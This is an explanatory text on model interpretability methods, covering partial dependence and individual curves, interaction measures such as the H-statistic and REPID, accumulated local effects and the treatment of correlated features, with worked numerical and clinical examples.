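| Shape | Likely causes | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Spike or dip at the mean or median | Imputed values | Mark the imputed cases and compare their outcomes with those of measured cases |
| Spike or dip at 0, −1, 99 or 999 | A default, or a code for "missing" | Look up the value in the data's documentation, recode it and retrain |
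| Step at a round number or at the end of the range | A form or instrument that cuts off values, or a treatment that starts at that value | Count the cases at the limit and ask the people who record the data |
| Direction opposite to what experts expect | Swapped codes, a closely related feature, or treatment of the patients at risk | Read some raw records, retrain without the related feature, and ask how hospitals treat these patients |
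| Flat end or flat stretch | Few or no cases there | Draw the histogram and treat the stretch as unknown |
| Many small spikes | Overfitting or imputation | Retrain on another random sample and see whether the spikes stay in place |
| No effect where experts expect one | A duplicate feature, or opposite effects that cancel out | Search for duplicates and draw individual curves |
| A sudden, very large jump | A feature recorded after the outcome (label leakage) | Find out when staff enter the value |

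Several of these checks depend on the range of the plot. Scikit-learn's default grid stops at the 95th percentile, so it would leave out a code such as 999, which lies far above the real values, if only a few patients had it. The analyst should extend the grid to the lowest and highest values in the data before searching for codes and limits.

A flat stretch in the middle of a curve can be as misleading as a spike. In a set of pneumonia records, Chen and colleagues found that the predicted risk of death was flat and slightly raised for heart rates from 38 to 125, which covers most healthy people. No patient in the data had a recorded heart rate in that range. For 91 percent of patients the heart rate was missing and appeared as 0, probably because staff had not written down normal results. The model had learned that a heart rate of 0 was the safest, and it based its predictions for the missing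 range on the abnormal rates on either side. It would work well as long as normal heart rates still appeared as 0, but it would overestimate risk at a hospital that began to record them. Earlier users of the data had not noticed the problem.

Experts' expectations can also be wrong, particularly about direction. Reversing the asthma codes in the pneumonia data, for example, would have damaged correct data.

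### After the diagnosis

The best repair is to collect the missing measurements, though this is rarely possible for old records. Otherwise the analyst can give missing values their own code and retrain. In an additive model, the curves are part of the model, so an expert can also redraw them. Chen and colleagues did this for heart rate by lowering the flat stretch to about the risk at 0. They advise against redrawing the curve for the P/F ratio, because any new curve would still assign the same contribution to risk to healthy patients with an imputed 323 and sicker patients with a measured 323.

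Developers of neural networks can instead require a certain shape during training. Claes, Geurts and Huynh-Thu (2026), in *Steering Neural Network Training through Interpretable Constraints Based on Partial Dependence*, trained networks to minimise

(1 − λ) × prediction error + λ × curve error

The prediction error is the mean squared difference between predictions and true outcomes. The curve error is the mean squared difference between the network's partial dependence curve and the curve an expert expects, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much this error counts. The expert supplies only a general form, such as a × ln(age) + b. The program first estimates a and b from the outcomes. It then alternates between training the network for 50 passes through the data and adjusting a and b to fit the network's current curve.

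They tested this on regression problems, which predict a quantity instead of a class. One problem was to predict the strength of concrete, which engineers expect to grow with the logarithm of its age. The constraint reduced the prediction error with 25 or 50 training samples, but with 100 the unconstrained network did about as well. In a harder test, the networks trained only on concrete up to 15 days old and then predicted the strength of 706 older samples. The constraint helped greatly in this test when the program enforced it at evenly spaced ages across the whole range, including ages missing from the training data. Enforcing it only at the ages in the training data helped little or not at all, and made the predictions worse when there were few samples.

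The method therefore helps most at the flat ends of a curve, where data are sparse and an expert knows what should happen. It needs reasonably accurate expert knowledge, and training takes longer because the program repeatedly recomputes the curve. Claes and colleagues did not test the method on classifiers. In the glucose model, it could also hide the fault. Forcing the curve to rise steadily would remove the valley from the plot, but patients without a test would still share the value 105 with patients who had one, and many of the untested patients would probably get scores that are too high. The constraint also applies only to the average curve, so the curves of individual patients could still have the wrong shape.

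### Whether people notice the faults

Finding faults this way depends on someone noticing a strange curve and asking what caused it. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues tested whether data scientists do this. They took census data on who earned more than $50,000 a year and, for 10 percent of the high earners, replaced the person's age with the mean, 38. The model's predictions then spiked at 38. Eleven data scientists at a large technology company explored the data and the model. Six used the plotted curves of an additive model, and five used SHAP, a tool that divides each prediction among the features.

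Only four of the eleven participants noticed anything odd about age, even though any mention of confusion or suspicion counted. On average, participants found 2.5 of the task's six common problems. Only one person spotted the problem of three different names for federal employees in the same column. The participants still rated their confidence that they understood the plots at 5.6 out of 7. One said of the spike, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

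Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience, using the same data and tools. About half saw charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. These participants had less confidence in the model, but few people in either group voiced a specific suspicion. Around two thirds of all participants rated the model as ready to deploy. Those who used the additive model's curves read their charts more accurately than those who used SHAP.

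The 2020 study had no group without explanation tools. *Interpretability Gone Bad* (Kaur, Conrad and colleagues, 2024) included one in a preregistered experiment with 119 practitioners. One group worked with ordinary code and data, two had fixed charts from an additive model or SHAP, and two had interactive dashboards from Microsoft or Google. The people with fixed charts spent about a fifth as long on the task as the group without tools, and their answers about the data and the model were 17 percent less accurate.

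The researchers had expected interactive features to make people think more carefully, but the dashboard users also settled for plausible but wrong answers, and they found the work harder. This is evidence against assuming that sliders like Prospector's improve understanding, although the experiment did not include Prospector. Experience with machine learning did not prevent these errors either. Participants who answered accurately tended to be less confident and more sceptical. Analysts could take the easy precaution of sketching the curve they expect before they see the real one, so that a valley at 105 would contradict their sketch. Neither study tested this.

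## Finding effects that the average hides

A partial dependence curve can be flat for a feature that the model relies on heavily. Suppose a classifier computes

score = 0.5 + 0.4 · x₁ · x₂

The values of x₁ are spread evenly between −1 and 1, and x₂ is equally likely to be 1 or −1 whatever the value of x₁. With x₁ set to 1, half the cases score 0.9 and the other half 0.1, so the average is 0.5. With x₁ set to 0.5, the scores are 0.7 and 0.3, which also average 0.5. The curve for x₂ is also flat at 0.5, because the positive and negative values of x₁ balance out. The two features alone determine the score, which ranges from 0.1 to 0.9, but an analyst would conclude from these two curves that the model ignores both.

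Effects in real models seldom cancel this neatly, but the average can still describe nobody, as the glucose curve did in the four-patient example.

### One curve for each case

Goldstein and colleagues proposed plotting the scores before averaging them, in what they called an individual conditional expectation (ICE) plot. For each background case, the analyst varies one feature, keeps the rest of the record fixed and joins that case's scores into a line. The plot needs the same queries as the partial dependence curve, so an analyst who has kept the separate scores can draw it without querying the classifier again. In the example, the lines for x₁ form a large X. Half rise from 0.1 to 0.9, with a slope of 0.4, and half fall from 0.9 to 0.1.

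If the model is additive in a feature, all its individual curves are parallel, though their heights may differ because, for example, an older patient can start from a higher risk. Curves that cross or spread apart indicate an interaction. Goldstein and colleagues also put a dot on each curve at the case's actual value, because every other point is a prediction for an invented case that may be unlike anything in the data. Herbinger (2023), in *On Grouping and Partitioning Approaches in Interpretable Machine Learning*, names interactions and predictions for cases unlike the data as the two usual reasons why individual effects differ from the average, so a curve that differs in shape from the others is not always a sign of an interaction.

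Differences in shape are hard to see when curves start at very different heights. The centred version subtracts from each curve its own value at a reference point, usually the lowest or highest value of the feature. If the curves for x₁ are centred at −1, they all start at 0 and end at either 0.8 or −0.8.

The derivative version plots the slope of each curve. Without interactions, all the slopes fall on a single line. In the example, they form two lines, at 0.4 and −0.4. This version is most useful for finding where an interaction occurs. In one simulation by Goldstein and colleagues, a feature acted as a switch at 0, and the slopes of its curves differed mainly between −0.025 and 0.025. Their software smooths each curve before computing slopes, which matters for tree models because their curves rise and fall in steps.

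Colouring the curves by a second feature can show what an interaction depends on. In the example, if curves with x₂ = 1 are red and those with x₂ = −1 are blue, every rising curve is red and every falling curve is blue. Goldstein and colleagues used colour on a random forest that predicted house prices in Boston neighbourhoods. On average, the predicted price barely changed with the age of the houses, but it tended to rise with age where houses had more rooms than the median and to fall where they had fewer.

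In one example, they used data from 156 patients in a clinical trial of depression treatments. The patients had received either cognitive therapy or the drug paroxetine, and the model was trained to predict their symptoms after 15 weeks from the treatment and 37 other features. The partial dependence curve for treatment was flat, which suggests that the choice makes no difference. But for individual patients, switching from therapy to the drug changed the prediction by anything from −3 to +3 points on the Hamilton depression scale, where a difference of three points is clinically significant. Colouring the lines by marital status showed that the model generally predicted better results from therapy for married patients and from the drug for unmarried ones. These are only predictions, and the model explained about 40 percent of the variation in its training data.

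Individual curves can also show variation behind an average that looks sensible. Goldstein and colleagues trained a random forest to classify diabetes in 332 Pima Indians, 109 of whom had the disease. The average log-odds of diabetes rose with the thickness of the triceps skin fold, as expected for a sign of obesity. But the curve was flat for many people with thick skin folds and rose steeply for others. The highest curves belonged mainly to younger people, for whom the estimated effect of a very thick skin fold was an extrapolation.

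### Could the pattern be chance?

Curves that are not parallel establish that the model contains an interaction. The model may have picked it up from noise, however, so an analyst who wants to know whether the interaction exists in the data needs a test. Goldstein and colleagues adapted one that works like a police lineup:

1. Fit an additive model to the outcomes, with one function for the feature of interest and another for all the other features together.
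2. Shuffle this model's errors and add them back to its predictions. This gives artificial outcomes in which the feature has no interactions.
3. Train the original type of model on the artificial outcomes and draw its individual curves.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are 19 such plots, and insert the real plot among them at random.
5. Ask someone to pick the plot that looks different.

A person who guesses will pick the real plot one time in 20, so a correct choice by someone who has not seen that plot before is significant at the 5 percent level. In the depression data, the plot for treatment clearly stood out. The test was much less decisive for a neural network that predicted the quality of white wine, where the real plot for acidity (pH) was easy to confuse with an artificial one.

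The procedure assumes a numerical outcome. For a classifier, the analyst can draw the artificial labels at random from the additive model's probabilities. Both versions require retraining the model 19 times, so someone who can only query the model cannot run the test.

### The H-statistic

Looking at plots becomes tedious when a model has many features, and a number would make it easier to rank the interactions. Friedman and Popescu (2008), in *Predictive learning via rule ensembles*, proposed one that compares the joint effect of two features, j and k, with the sum of their separate effects:

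H² = Σ [ PDⱼₖ(xⱼ, xₖ) − PDⱼ(xⱼ) − PDₖ(xₖ) ]² / Σ PDⱼₖ(xⱼ, xₖ)²

Here PDⱼ and PDₖ are the partial dependence curves of the two features, and PDⱼₖ is their two-feature surface. The analyst first shifts all three to have a mean of zero, then sums over the cases in the data. H² is the share of the variation in the surface that the two curves do not account for. It is 0 if the features do not interact.

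In the cancelling example, the shifted surface is 0.4 · x₁ · x₂ and both shifted curves are 0 everywhere. The numerator of H² therefore equals its denominator, so H² and H are both 1, the value for a pure interaction.

An interaction can have a high H and still have little effect on the scores. If the 0.4 in the example were 0.001, all scores would lie between 0.499 and 0.501, and H would still be 1. Friedman and Popescu noted that an interaction can be statistically significant but have little influence. For analysts who care only about influential interactions, they suggested dividing by the variation in the whole model's score instead.

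This weakness can make H rank interactions in the wrong order. In simulations in *REPID* (Herbinger, Bischl and Casalicchio, 2022), weakening a feature's separate effect raised H for its interaction with another feature, although the interaction had not changed. In another simulation from the paper, H was close to 1 for two pairs of features even though one interaction was twice as strong as the other. *A Simple and Effective Model-Based Variable Importance Measure* (Greenwell, Boehmke and McCarthy, 2018) tested H on artificial data with one true interacting pair. The two pairs with the highest H contained only features that had no effect on the outcome, probably because the joint effect of irrelevant features is close to zero, so H divides one tiny number by another.

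H also depends on how the features vary together. For age and glucose in the four-patient example, H² is 0.025. If the clinic instead had one patient for each combination of age (younger or older) and glucose (low or high), H² for the same model would be 0.058. When two features are closely correlated, a model can also learn the curved effect of one as an interaction between both, and H will then measure an interaction that the real process lacks.

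Even without correlation, H is rarely exactly 0 in a fitted model, and no fixed value separates weak interactions from strong ones. Friedman and Popescu therefore recommended comparing H with its values in models trained on artificial data without interactions, much as in the lineup test.

The number of queries grows with the square of the number of cases. With 100 cases, each surface or curve in the formula takes 100 × 100 queries. A model with 11 features has 55 pairs, so computing H for all of them requires 55 surfaces and 11 curves, or 66 × 10,000 = 660,000 queries. With 1,000 cases, it takes 66 million.

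### Splitting the data until the curves agree

The flat curve for x₁ misleads because it averages two groups with opposite slopes. Regional methods look for such groups automatically and draw a separate partial dependence curve for each. REPID, the method that Herbinger, Bischl and Casalicchio introduced, finds them with a decision tree. It first centres each individual curve on its own mean, so that only differences in shape count. It then measures the disagreement among the curves in a group:

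R = Σ over cases Σ over grid values [ case's centred curve − group's average centred curve ]²

The program tries every threshold on every other feature and keeps the split that minimizes the sum of R over the two new groups. It then repeats this within each group.

With 100 cases from the example and the grid −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, the centred curves for x₁ are 0.4v or −0.4v at each grid value v, and their average is 0. Each case adds 0.16 × (1 + 0.25 + 0 + 0.25 + 1) = 0.4 to the disagreement, so R is 40. Splitting on x₂ separates the rising lines from the falling ones, so R drops to 0 in both groups and the two regional curves describe the model exactly.

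The curves for x₂ are harder to separate. Their slopes are 0.4 · x₁, which ranges continuously from −0.4 to 0.4, so no small set of groups can match them all. The best single split, at x₁ = 0, removes 75 percent of the disagreement. Splitting both halves again raises the total to 94 percent.

REPID users can control when the tree stops splitting. They can limit its depth, set a minimum number of cases per group, and require each split to remove at least a chosen fraction of the disagreement that the split above it removed. In the tree for x₂, the first split removes 75 percent of the original disagreement, and each of the next two would remove 9.4 percent. With the fraction set to 0.15, each of those two would have to remove at least 11.25 percent, so the tree stops at two groups. With the fraction set to 0.1, the requirement is 7.5 percent, so the tree grows to at least four groups.

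Herbinger and colleagues applied REPID to a random forest that predicted which Titanic passengers survived. The average curve of predicted survival against age fell until about age 20 and then levelled off. Splits on sex, ticket class, fare and port of embarkation removed 64 percent of the disagreement among the individual curves. For men in the middle and lower classes, the predicted chance of survival dropped sharply between birth and the age of 20 to 30. For women in the upper and middle classes, it was high at every age.

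REPID builds a separate tree for each feature, so an analyst who studies ten features may have to remember ten ways of dividing the cases. *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (Herbinger, Wright and colleagues, 2023) presents GADGET, which adds up the disagreement over several features and looks for one set of groups that suits them all. Herbinger and colleagues tested it on a close relative of the cancelling example, in which the effect of one feature changes sign when another crosses 0. A single split, at −0.003, removed 98.6 percent of the disagreement among the first feature's curves.

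They also examined a model trained to reproduce the risk categories of COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. On average, the predicted risk was only slightly higher for African-American than for white defendants. GADGET divided the 3,373 defendants into four groups by age and number of earlier crimes, which removed 86 percent of the disagreement across all five features. The differences by ethnicity and gender appeared especially large among people over 32 with many earlier crimes and people under 32 with few. A check for discrimination based only on the average curves would have understated these differences. The finding does not show how COMPAS itself works, because the model was only trained to reproduce its risk categories.

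GADGET can also find groups that are not real, especially when features are correlated. To prevent this, Herbinger and colleagues shuffle the outcomes among the cases, retrain the model 100 or 200 times and keep only features whose curves differ from one another more than they do in 95 percent of the shuffled runs. Strong correlation still causes problems. In the sign-change example, with a correlation of 0.9 between the two features and a neural network as the model, GADGET chose the right feature for its first split in only 70 percent of runs when it used individual curves, but in every run when it used accumulated local effects, which measure small changes in score on nearby cases only.

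Any method that makes one split at a time will miss some interactions. Suppose the score is 0.5 + 0.4 · x₁ · x₂ · x₃, with x₃ also equal to 1 or −1 equally often. The individual curves for x₁ still form an X. But if the program splits on x₂ alone, half the curves in each group still rise and half fall, and the same happens with x₃. No first split reduces the disagreement, so the program stops before making the second split that would have separated the curves.

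The groups may also change if someone trains the model again. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) introduces CALM, a type of model made of regional curves, which finds its groups in much the same way as REPID. Across 24 data sets with 376 features, five refits on overlapping parts of the data gave a feature the same tree in 71 percent of cases. That figure somewhat overstates the groups' stability, because it includes features that no refit split.

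### Surfaces and heatmaps

A two-feature surface can show a gradual interaction without dividing it into groups. For the cancelling example, the surface is a saddle, with scores of 0.9 at two opposite corners and 0.1 at the other two. In the CALM paper's artificial regression problem with a gradual interaction, a model with surfaces explained 97.2 percent of the variation in the outcome. CALM, which had to cut one feature into four ranges, explained 95.8 percent. When the effect of one feature depended on the signs of two others, CALM explained 99.0 percent and the model with surfaces 71.1 percent, because a surface can include only two features.

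Surfaces are also harder to read. In the same paper's user study, 25 people answered questions about how the hour of the day affects predicted bicycle rentals. They got 54 percent right with regional curves and 34 percent with a main curve and heatmaps. Experienced participants had as much trouble with the heatmaps as the others. The study did not balance the order of the two displays or the data sets, which may explain part of the gap.

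*SAILS* (Heiß, Herbinger and colleagues, 2026) offers an alternative for gradual interactions. The method divides the range of one feature into intervals and records how much each case's prediction changes across the interval it falls in. For each interval, it fits an additive model that predicts these changes from the other features. In the cancelling example, the change per unit of x₁ would be 0.4 · x₂ in every interval, so a single line would describe the whole interaction. When the pattern differs between intervals, SAILS draws one curve for each. On a model of electricity use in Tetouan, Morocco, it showed that weak sunlight raised predicted demand during the day, presumably because people turned on lights. So far, SAILS is designed only for numerical predictions, and its sorting of interactions into simple and complex forms becomes unreliable when features are strongly correlated.

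With 11 features there are 55 possible surfaces, and a heatmap of interaction strength can help an analyst choose among them. Each feature has a row and a column, and each cell's shade shows how strongly that pair interacts. Shading by H is risky because pairs of irrelevant features can come out darkest. Dividing by the variation in the whole model's score, as Friedman and Popescu suggested, is safer because it leaves such pairs pale. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) describes a measure of pairwise strength that avoids scoring cases far from the data. A heatmap of pairs still does not reveal the three-feature product above, because averaging over the remaining feature cancels the effect and leaves all three surfaces flat.

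### What each tool costs

The numbers below show the extra computation needed beyond the ordinary partial dependence curves, for a model with 11 features, 1,000 background cases and 50 grid values per feature.

| Tool | Extra cost | When it is worth it |
|---|---|---|
| Individual curves | None | Always; with many cases, draw a random sample of the lines |
| Regional curves (REPID) | No queries, since the program regroups stored curves | The individual curves are not parallel and the reason is unclear |
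| One surface, 50 by 50 | 2.5 million queries | A particular pair is under suspicion and its effect changes gradually |
| Heatmap of all pairs, using 100 cases | 660,000 queries | There are too many features to inspect one by one |
| Lineup or shuffling test | 19 to 200 retrained models | The claim is about the data as well as the model |

An analyst can skip everything below the first row for any feature whose individual curves are parallel. For a spam filter with 57 features, Herbinger and colleagues first set aside 27 whose curves had nearly the same shape. The shuffling test then removed another 18, which left 12 to study. GADGET sorted the e-mails into five groups, which removed 67 percent of the disagreement among those 12 features' curves.

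## Handling features that vary together

Patients with high blood glucose usually also have a high HbA1c, a lab value that reflects average glucose over about three months. A partial dependence curve for glucose changes each patient's glucose but leaves their HbA1c as it was. The average at a glucose of 250 therefore includes many invented patients whose HbA1c is healthy. Querying a model at combinations of values that rarely occur in the data is called extrapolation, and curves for individual patients involve just as much of it.

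Some combinations of feature values are impossible. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, consider a model that includes both sex and pregnancy. Shuffling the pregnancy entries produces as many queries about pregnant men as about pregnant women. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, give the further examples of retired children and people who finished high school before they were born.

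### Why training leaves these scores open

A learning algorithm fits a model's scores to the training cases, so it does not correct strange scores where there are no cases. Suppose two features, x₁ and x₂, are equal in every case. Model A returns x₁ and model B returns x₂, so they give the same score to every real case and cannot be distinguished by testing on real data. The algorithm may produce one or the other depending on a detail such as which of two equally good splits a tree tries first. Yet the partial dependence curve for x₁ rises with a slope of 1 for model A and is flat for model B. This difference comes entirely from queries in which x₁ and x₂ differ.

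Hooker and Mentch simulated a milder version. The outcome was x₁ plus a little noise, and x₂ had no influence on it but had a correlation of 0.9 with x₁. They trained random forests on 200 such cases. The forests' predictions correctly depended on x₁ alone where there were data, but they depended on both features in the empty corners, where one feature is high and the other low. A tree has no training cases in a corner, so it predicts the average of nearby cases in the same leaf. Sometimes those cases have a similar x₁ and sometimes a similar x₂, which makes x₂ look important. A hundred neural networks trained on data of this kind agreed fairly well near the cases but much less in the corners, so a curve from any one network was partly due to chance.

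In another simulation, Hooker and Mentch made the outcome a weighted sum of ten features and ranked the features by how much shuffling each one worsened the predictions. When the features were independent, every type of model ranked them correctly. When the first two had a correlation of 0.9, forests and neural networks ranked them above three other features with the same weight, and often above one with a larger weight. Linear regression still ranked them correctly. The misranking therefore requires both correlated features and a flexible model. A linear model also extrapolates, but only along a straight line, which matched the true relationship here.

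When two features vary together, partial dependence curves can be misleading even if the model predicts accurately. In *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, Apley (2016) trained neural networks on 200 cases in which two features were nearly equal. The networks explained about 97 percent of the variation in the outcome, roughly as much as the noise allowed. Across 50 repetitions, many of their partial dependence curves were still too inaccurate to be useful for understanding the true effects.

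Borgonovo and colleagues found an even more extreme case in data on Boston house prices. Of their three models, a regression with interaction terms predicted best on test data. To explain its prediction of $6,000 for one house, the tool SHAP ran the model on combinations of feature values for which it predicted prices as low as −$1 million, and SHAP attributed a contribution of $448,000 to the property tax rate. Extrapolation affected their random forest much less, probably because a forest averages outcomes from its training data and cannot predict a value outside their range.

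### Averaging over cases that have the value

An obvious remedy is to average the scores at glucose 250 only over patients whose glucose really is about 250. This gives the conditional average that Friedman considered and rejected:

M(v) = E[ f(v, Z) | X = v ]

Here X is the feature, Z is all the other features, and the expectation covers only cases where X equals v. In practice the analyst uses cases where X falls in a small range around v. The queries then describe realistic patients, but, as Friedman objected, the curve mixes in the effects of features that vary with X.

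The conditional average rises with x₁ at a slope of 1 for both model A and model B, although model B ignores x₁. The conditional average can also hide an effect. If a model returns x₁ + x₂ and x₂ always equals −x₁, the conditional average is flat for both features, although raising either one alone would raise the score. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* describes the same problem for measures of feature importance and notes that it matters most if someone can later control the two features separately.

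### Faithful to the model or to the data

Researchers disagree about whether an explanation should attribute anything to x₁ in model B. The debate is mainly about Shapley values, which SHAP uses to divide a prediction among the features. Computing them means comparing average scores with some features known and the rest unknown, so the analyst must decide how to fill in the unknown ones. The analyst can take values from all cases, as in partial dependence, or only from cases that match the known features, as in the conditional average. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) sets out both sides.

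The main argument for filling in from all cases is that an explanation of a model should leave out features the model does not use. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model on 25,535 people to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. The model did not use BMI, but the conditional calculation still gave BMI a share of the predictions because it is correlated with the other features. If a bank explained a loan refusal this way, the applicant could waste a lot of effort changing something the model does not use.

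They tested that situation with a model of loan defaults. For each applicant, they ranked the features by their Shapley values and reset them to the average one by one. The predicted risk fell much faster with the ranking that ignored correlations. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because that ranking was almost bound to do better. In a linear model, a Shapley value that ignores correlations is the feature's weight times its distance from the average, which is exactly how much the reset changes the log-odds.

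The other side objects to the impossible cases. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), Aas, Jullum and Løland argued that in risk management these cases lead to implausibly large contributions for highly correlated features, much like the 448 for the Boston house. Conditional values can also help detect bias. A lender may leave out a sensitive feature such as ethnicity, but the model can still depend on it through postcode and income. A share for the omitted feature would reveal this, but so would checking the correlations directly.

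Conditional values may also suit a scientist who wants to learn about nature more than about a particular model. Chen and colleagues simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes and trained a sparse linear model, which tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the others. Ranking genes by their conditional values recovered more of the 40. But a linear model that spreads its weights over correlated genes also spread the credit among them, without any conditional calculation.

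Chen and colleagues conclude that the choice depends on the application, and that being true to the model is best for most work that aims to explain the model itself. This seems right for an analyst studying a classifier, since model B does ignore x₁. The difference between A and B doesn't matter as long as the two features stay equal. But if the lab replaces the instrument that measures x₁ and its readings shift, only model A's scores will change.

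### Accumulated local effects, step by step

Apley proposed accumulated local effects (ALE), and later published the method with Jingyu Zhu, to isolate a feature's own effect while keeping the queries close to real cases. For glucose, the procedure is:

1. Divide the range of glucose into intervals. Apley placed the boundaries at quantiles, so that each interval holds the same number of patients.
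2. For each patient, set glucose to the upper end of the interval that contains their actual value and record the score. Do the same for the lower end, and subtract the second score from the first.
3. Average these differences within each interval.
4. Add up the averages from left to right. The running total at the end of each interval is a point on the curve.
5. Centre the curve by subtracting its average over the patients.

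As a formula, before centring:

ALE(v) = Σ over intervals up to v [ average over cases in the interval of f(upper end, z) − f(lower end, z) ]

The subtraction in step 2 removes the influence of the other features. For example, if the score is x₁ + x₂², a case has the same x₂² in both queries, so that term cancels and only the change in x₁ remains. The conditional average doesn't include this subtraction, so its curve for x₁ mixes the linear effect of x₁ with the quadratic effect of x₂.

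Suppose a model's raw score is x₁ · x₂. The two features are equal in each of four background cases, with values 0.3, 0.7, 1.2 and 1.8. The intervals for x₁ run from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 2.

Two cases, 0.3 and 0.7, lie in the lower interval. Raising x₁ from 0 to 1 while x₂ stays the same raises their scores by 0.3 and 0.7, or 0.5 on average. In the upper interval, raising x₁ from 1 to 2 raises the scores of the other two cases by 1.2 and 1.8, or 1.5 on average. The running total is therefore 0 at x₁ = 0, 0.5 at x₁ = 1 and 2 at x₁ = 2. The partial dependence curve averages the scores of all four cases at every value of x₁. Their average x₂ is 1, so the curve equals x₁. The conditional average at x₁ = v covers only cases with that value. If the pattern in the data holds, these cases also have x₂ = v, so the average is v².

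| x₁ | ALE, uncentred | Partial dependence | Conditional average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

Apley's formula centres the ALE curve by subtracting its average over the cases, using the curve's value at the upper end of each case's interval. The average is (0.5 + 0.5 + 2 + 2) / 4 = 1.25, so the centred values are −1.25, −0.75 and 0.75.

The three curves differ because they handle x₂ differently. Among cases that follow the pattern, both features rise together, and the score rises by 1 between 0 and 1 and by 3 between 1 and 2. The conditional averages for x₁ and x₂ each include this whole increase, so an analyst who reads both curves counts it twice. The ALE curves split the increase equally, so each rises by 0.5 over the first interval and 1.5 over the second. The partial dependence curve has the same slope everywhere because it combines every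 value of x₁ with the same mix of x₂ values, including pairs such as x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 0.3 that never occur together.

All three are calculated correctly. This model returns the product everywhere, so its predictions in the corners with no data are as sound as the rest. Partial dependence and ALE differ here only because x₁ interacts with a feature that varies with it. A gap between the two curves therefore doesn't prove that the model has extrapolated badly.

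ALE gives the same slope of 1 for model A and flat line for model B as partial dependence does. It can do so only because it moves x₁ to the two ends of each interval, slightly away from x₂, so it still extrapolates a little.

ALE also needs few queries, only two per case however many intervals there are. For 1,000 cases it takes 2,000 queries, compared with 50,000 for a partial dependence curve on 50 grid values. Apley used both methods on a boosted tree model of whether people earned more than $50,000, with 30,162 cases. An ALE curve took about 9 seconds and a partial dependence curve about 9 minutes. The results were nearly identical, so correlated features do not always distort a partial dependence curve.

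### What ALE cannot do

The result depends on the intervals. In the four-patient diabetes example, a single interval from glucose 90 to 170 gives a rise of 0.55, the same as the partial dependence curve, and needs the same unrealistic queries. With a boundary at 130, the rise is 0.70, because the 70-year-old is the only patient in the upper interval. The second figure reflects what happens at high glucose for patients who really have it, but it is based on only one such patient. Wide intervals can blur the curve and require extrapolation again, while narrow ones leave too few cases in each average. Apley used 500 intervals for the income data, with about 60 people in each.

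Heiß, Bögel and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation*, found that ALE is particularly sensitive to the number of cases. In their simulations, using training data caused negligible bias, and the larger size of the training set mattered more, although held-out data are preferable in theory. An analyst with few held-out cases may therefore do better to compute ALE on the training data.

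Categories such as the four types of chest pain have no natural order, and ALE needs one to determine which values are neighbours. An analyst can place categories next to each other if their patients have similar values on other features. The order doesn't matter when there are only two categories, but with more, a different order can change the curve, so the plot should show the order used.

Like any average, ALE can hide interactions. If x₁ and x₂ in the product model are normally distributed with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ, the centred ALE curve for x₁ is ρ(x₁² − 1), while the partial dependence curve is flat at 0. Apley doubted that either curve means much alone when the interaction is this strong. He recommended plotting the two features together and did not claim that the ALE curve is better here.

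ALE plots for pairs are easy to misread because they show only what the interaction adds to the two separate curves. In the income model, the plot for age and working hours falls by 0.5 for 75-year-olds between 35 and 80 hours a week. Adding the separate curve for hours turns this into a rise of about 0.6 on the log-odds scale. Apley's program fills cells that contain no cases with the value from the nearest cell that has data, and marks them with black rectangles.

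An ALE curve also doesn't show how the prediction would change for a single case, because each interval uses different cases. In the worked example the curve rises by 2, but for the case with both features at 0.3, raising x₁ from 0 to 2 would raise the score by only 0.6. A doctor who wants to know what the model would predict for a patient at another glucose value has to run it on that patient's record with the new value and check that the altered record is plausible.

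### Newer versions of ALE

Gkolemis, Dalamagas and colleagues (2023), in *RHALE*, address both the choice of intervals and the hidden variation. Their method computes each case's local effect, meaning the slope of the score at the case's actual values. It then chooses intervals of different widths that minimise

Σ over intervals (1 − 0.2 × share of cases in the interval) × variance of the local effects × width

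subject to a minimum number of cases in each, typically a twentieth of the data. The variance term favours cuts where the effect changes, and the discount for well-filled intervals favours wide ones elsewhere. RHALE plots the average effect together with the spread of the local effects in each interval.

In one example with 100 cases, a feature had a slope of 5 for about half of the cases and −5 for the others. ALE with 20 equal intervals, each with about five cases, gave averages far from the true value of 0. RHALE used a single interval and showed the two groups of slopes. Another example used a function of two nearly equal features. The effect was the same for all realistic cases, and RHALE showed no variation, but the individual curves had different shapes, which suggested that the effect varied from case to case.

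RHALE needs slopes, so it suits neural networks but not tree models, whose slope is zero almost everywhere. It also measures variation separately within each interval, so it shows how much cases differ across the whole range but doesn't follow individual cases from one interval to the next. The path version of ALE in *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* adds up individual local effects along paths through the data before averaging, but it is designed to give each feature a single importance score, not to produce a curve for each patient.

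Caicedo, De La Hoz and Alférez (2026), in *NObSP*, criticise ALE for accumulating numerical errors. They instead split a neural network's prediction into one function per feature and a remainder for interactions. Their method requires access to the network's second-to-last layer, so someone who can only query the model cannot use it.

### Changing linked features realistically

Analysts can also keep the queries realistic through conditional perturbation, which gives a feature only new values that are plausible given the rest of the record. Borgonovo and colleagues propose a procedure that first uses ranks to convert each feature to a bell-shaped scale. It then predicts the feature being changed from all the others, shuffles the prediction errors among the cases, adds them back to the predictions and converts the results to the original units. A patient with a healthy HbA1c might then receive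 a somewhat different glucose value, but not 250. The new records follow the same distribution as the real ones if the features are jointly normal on the bell-shaped scale.

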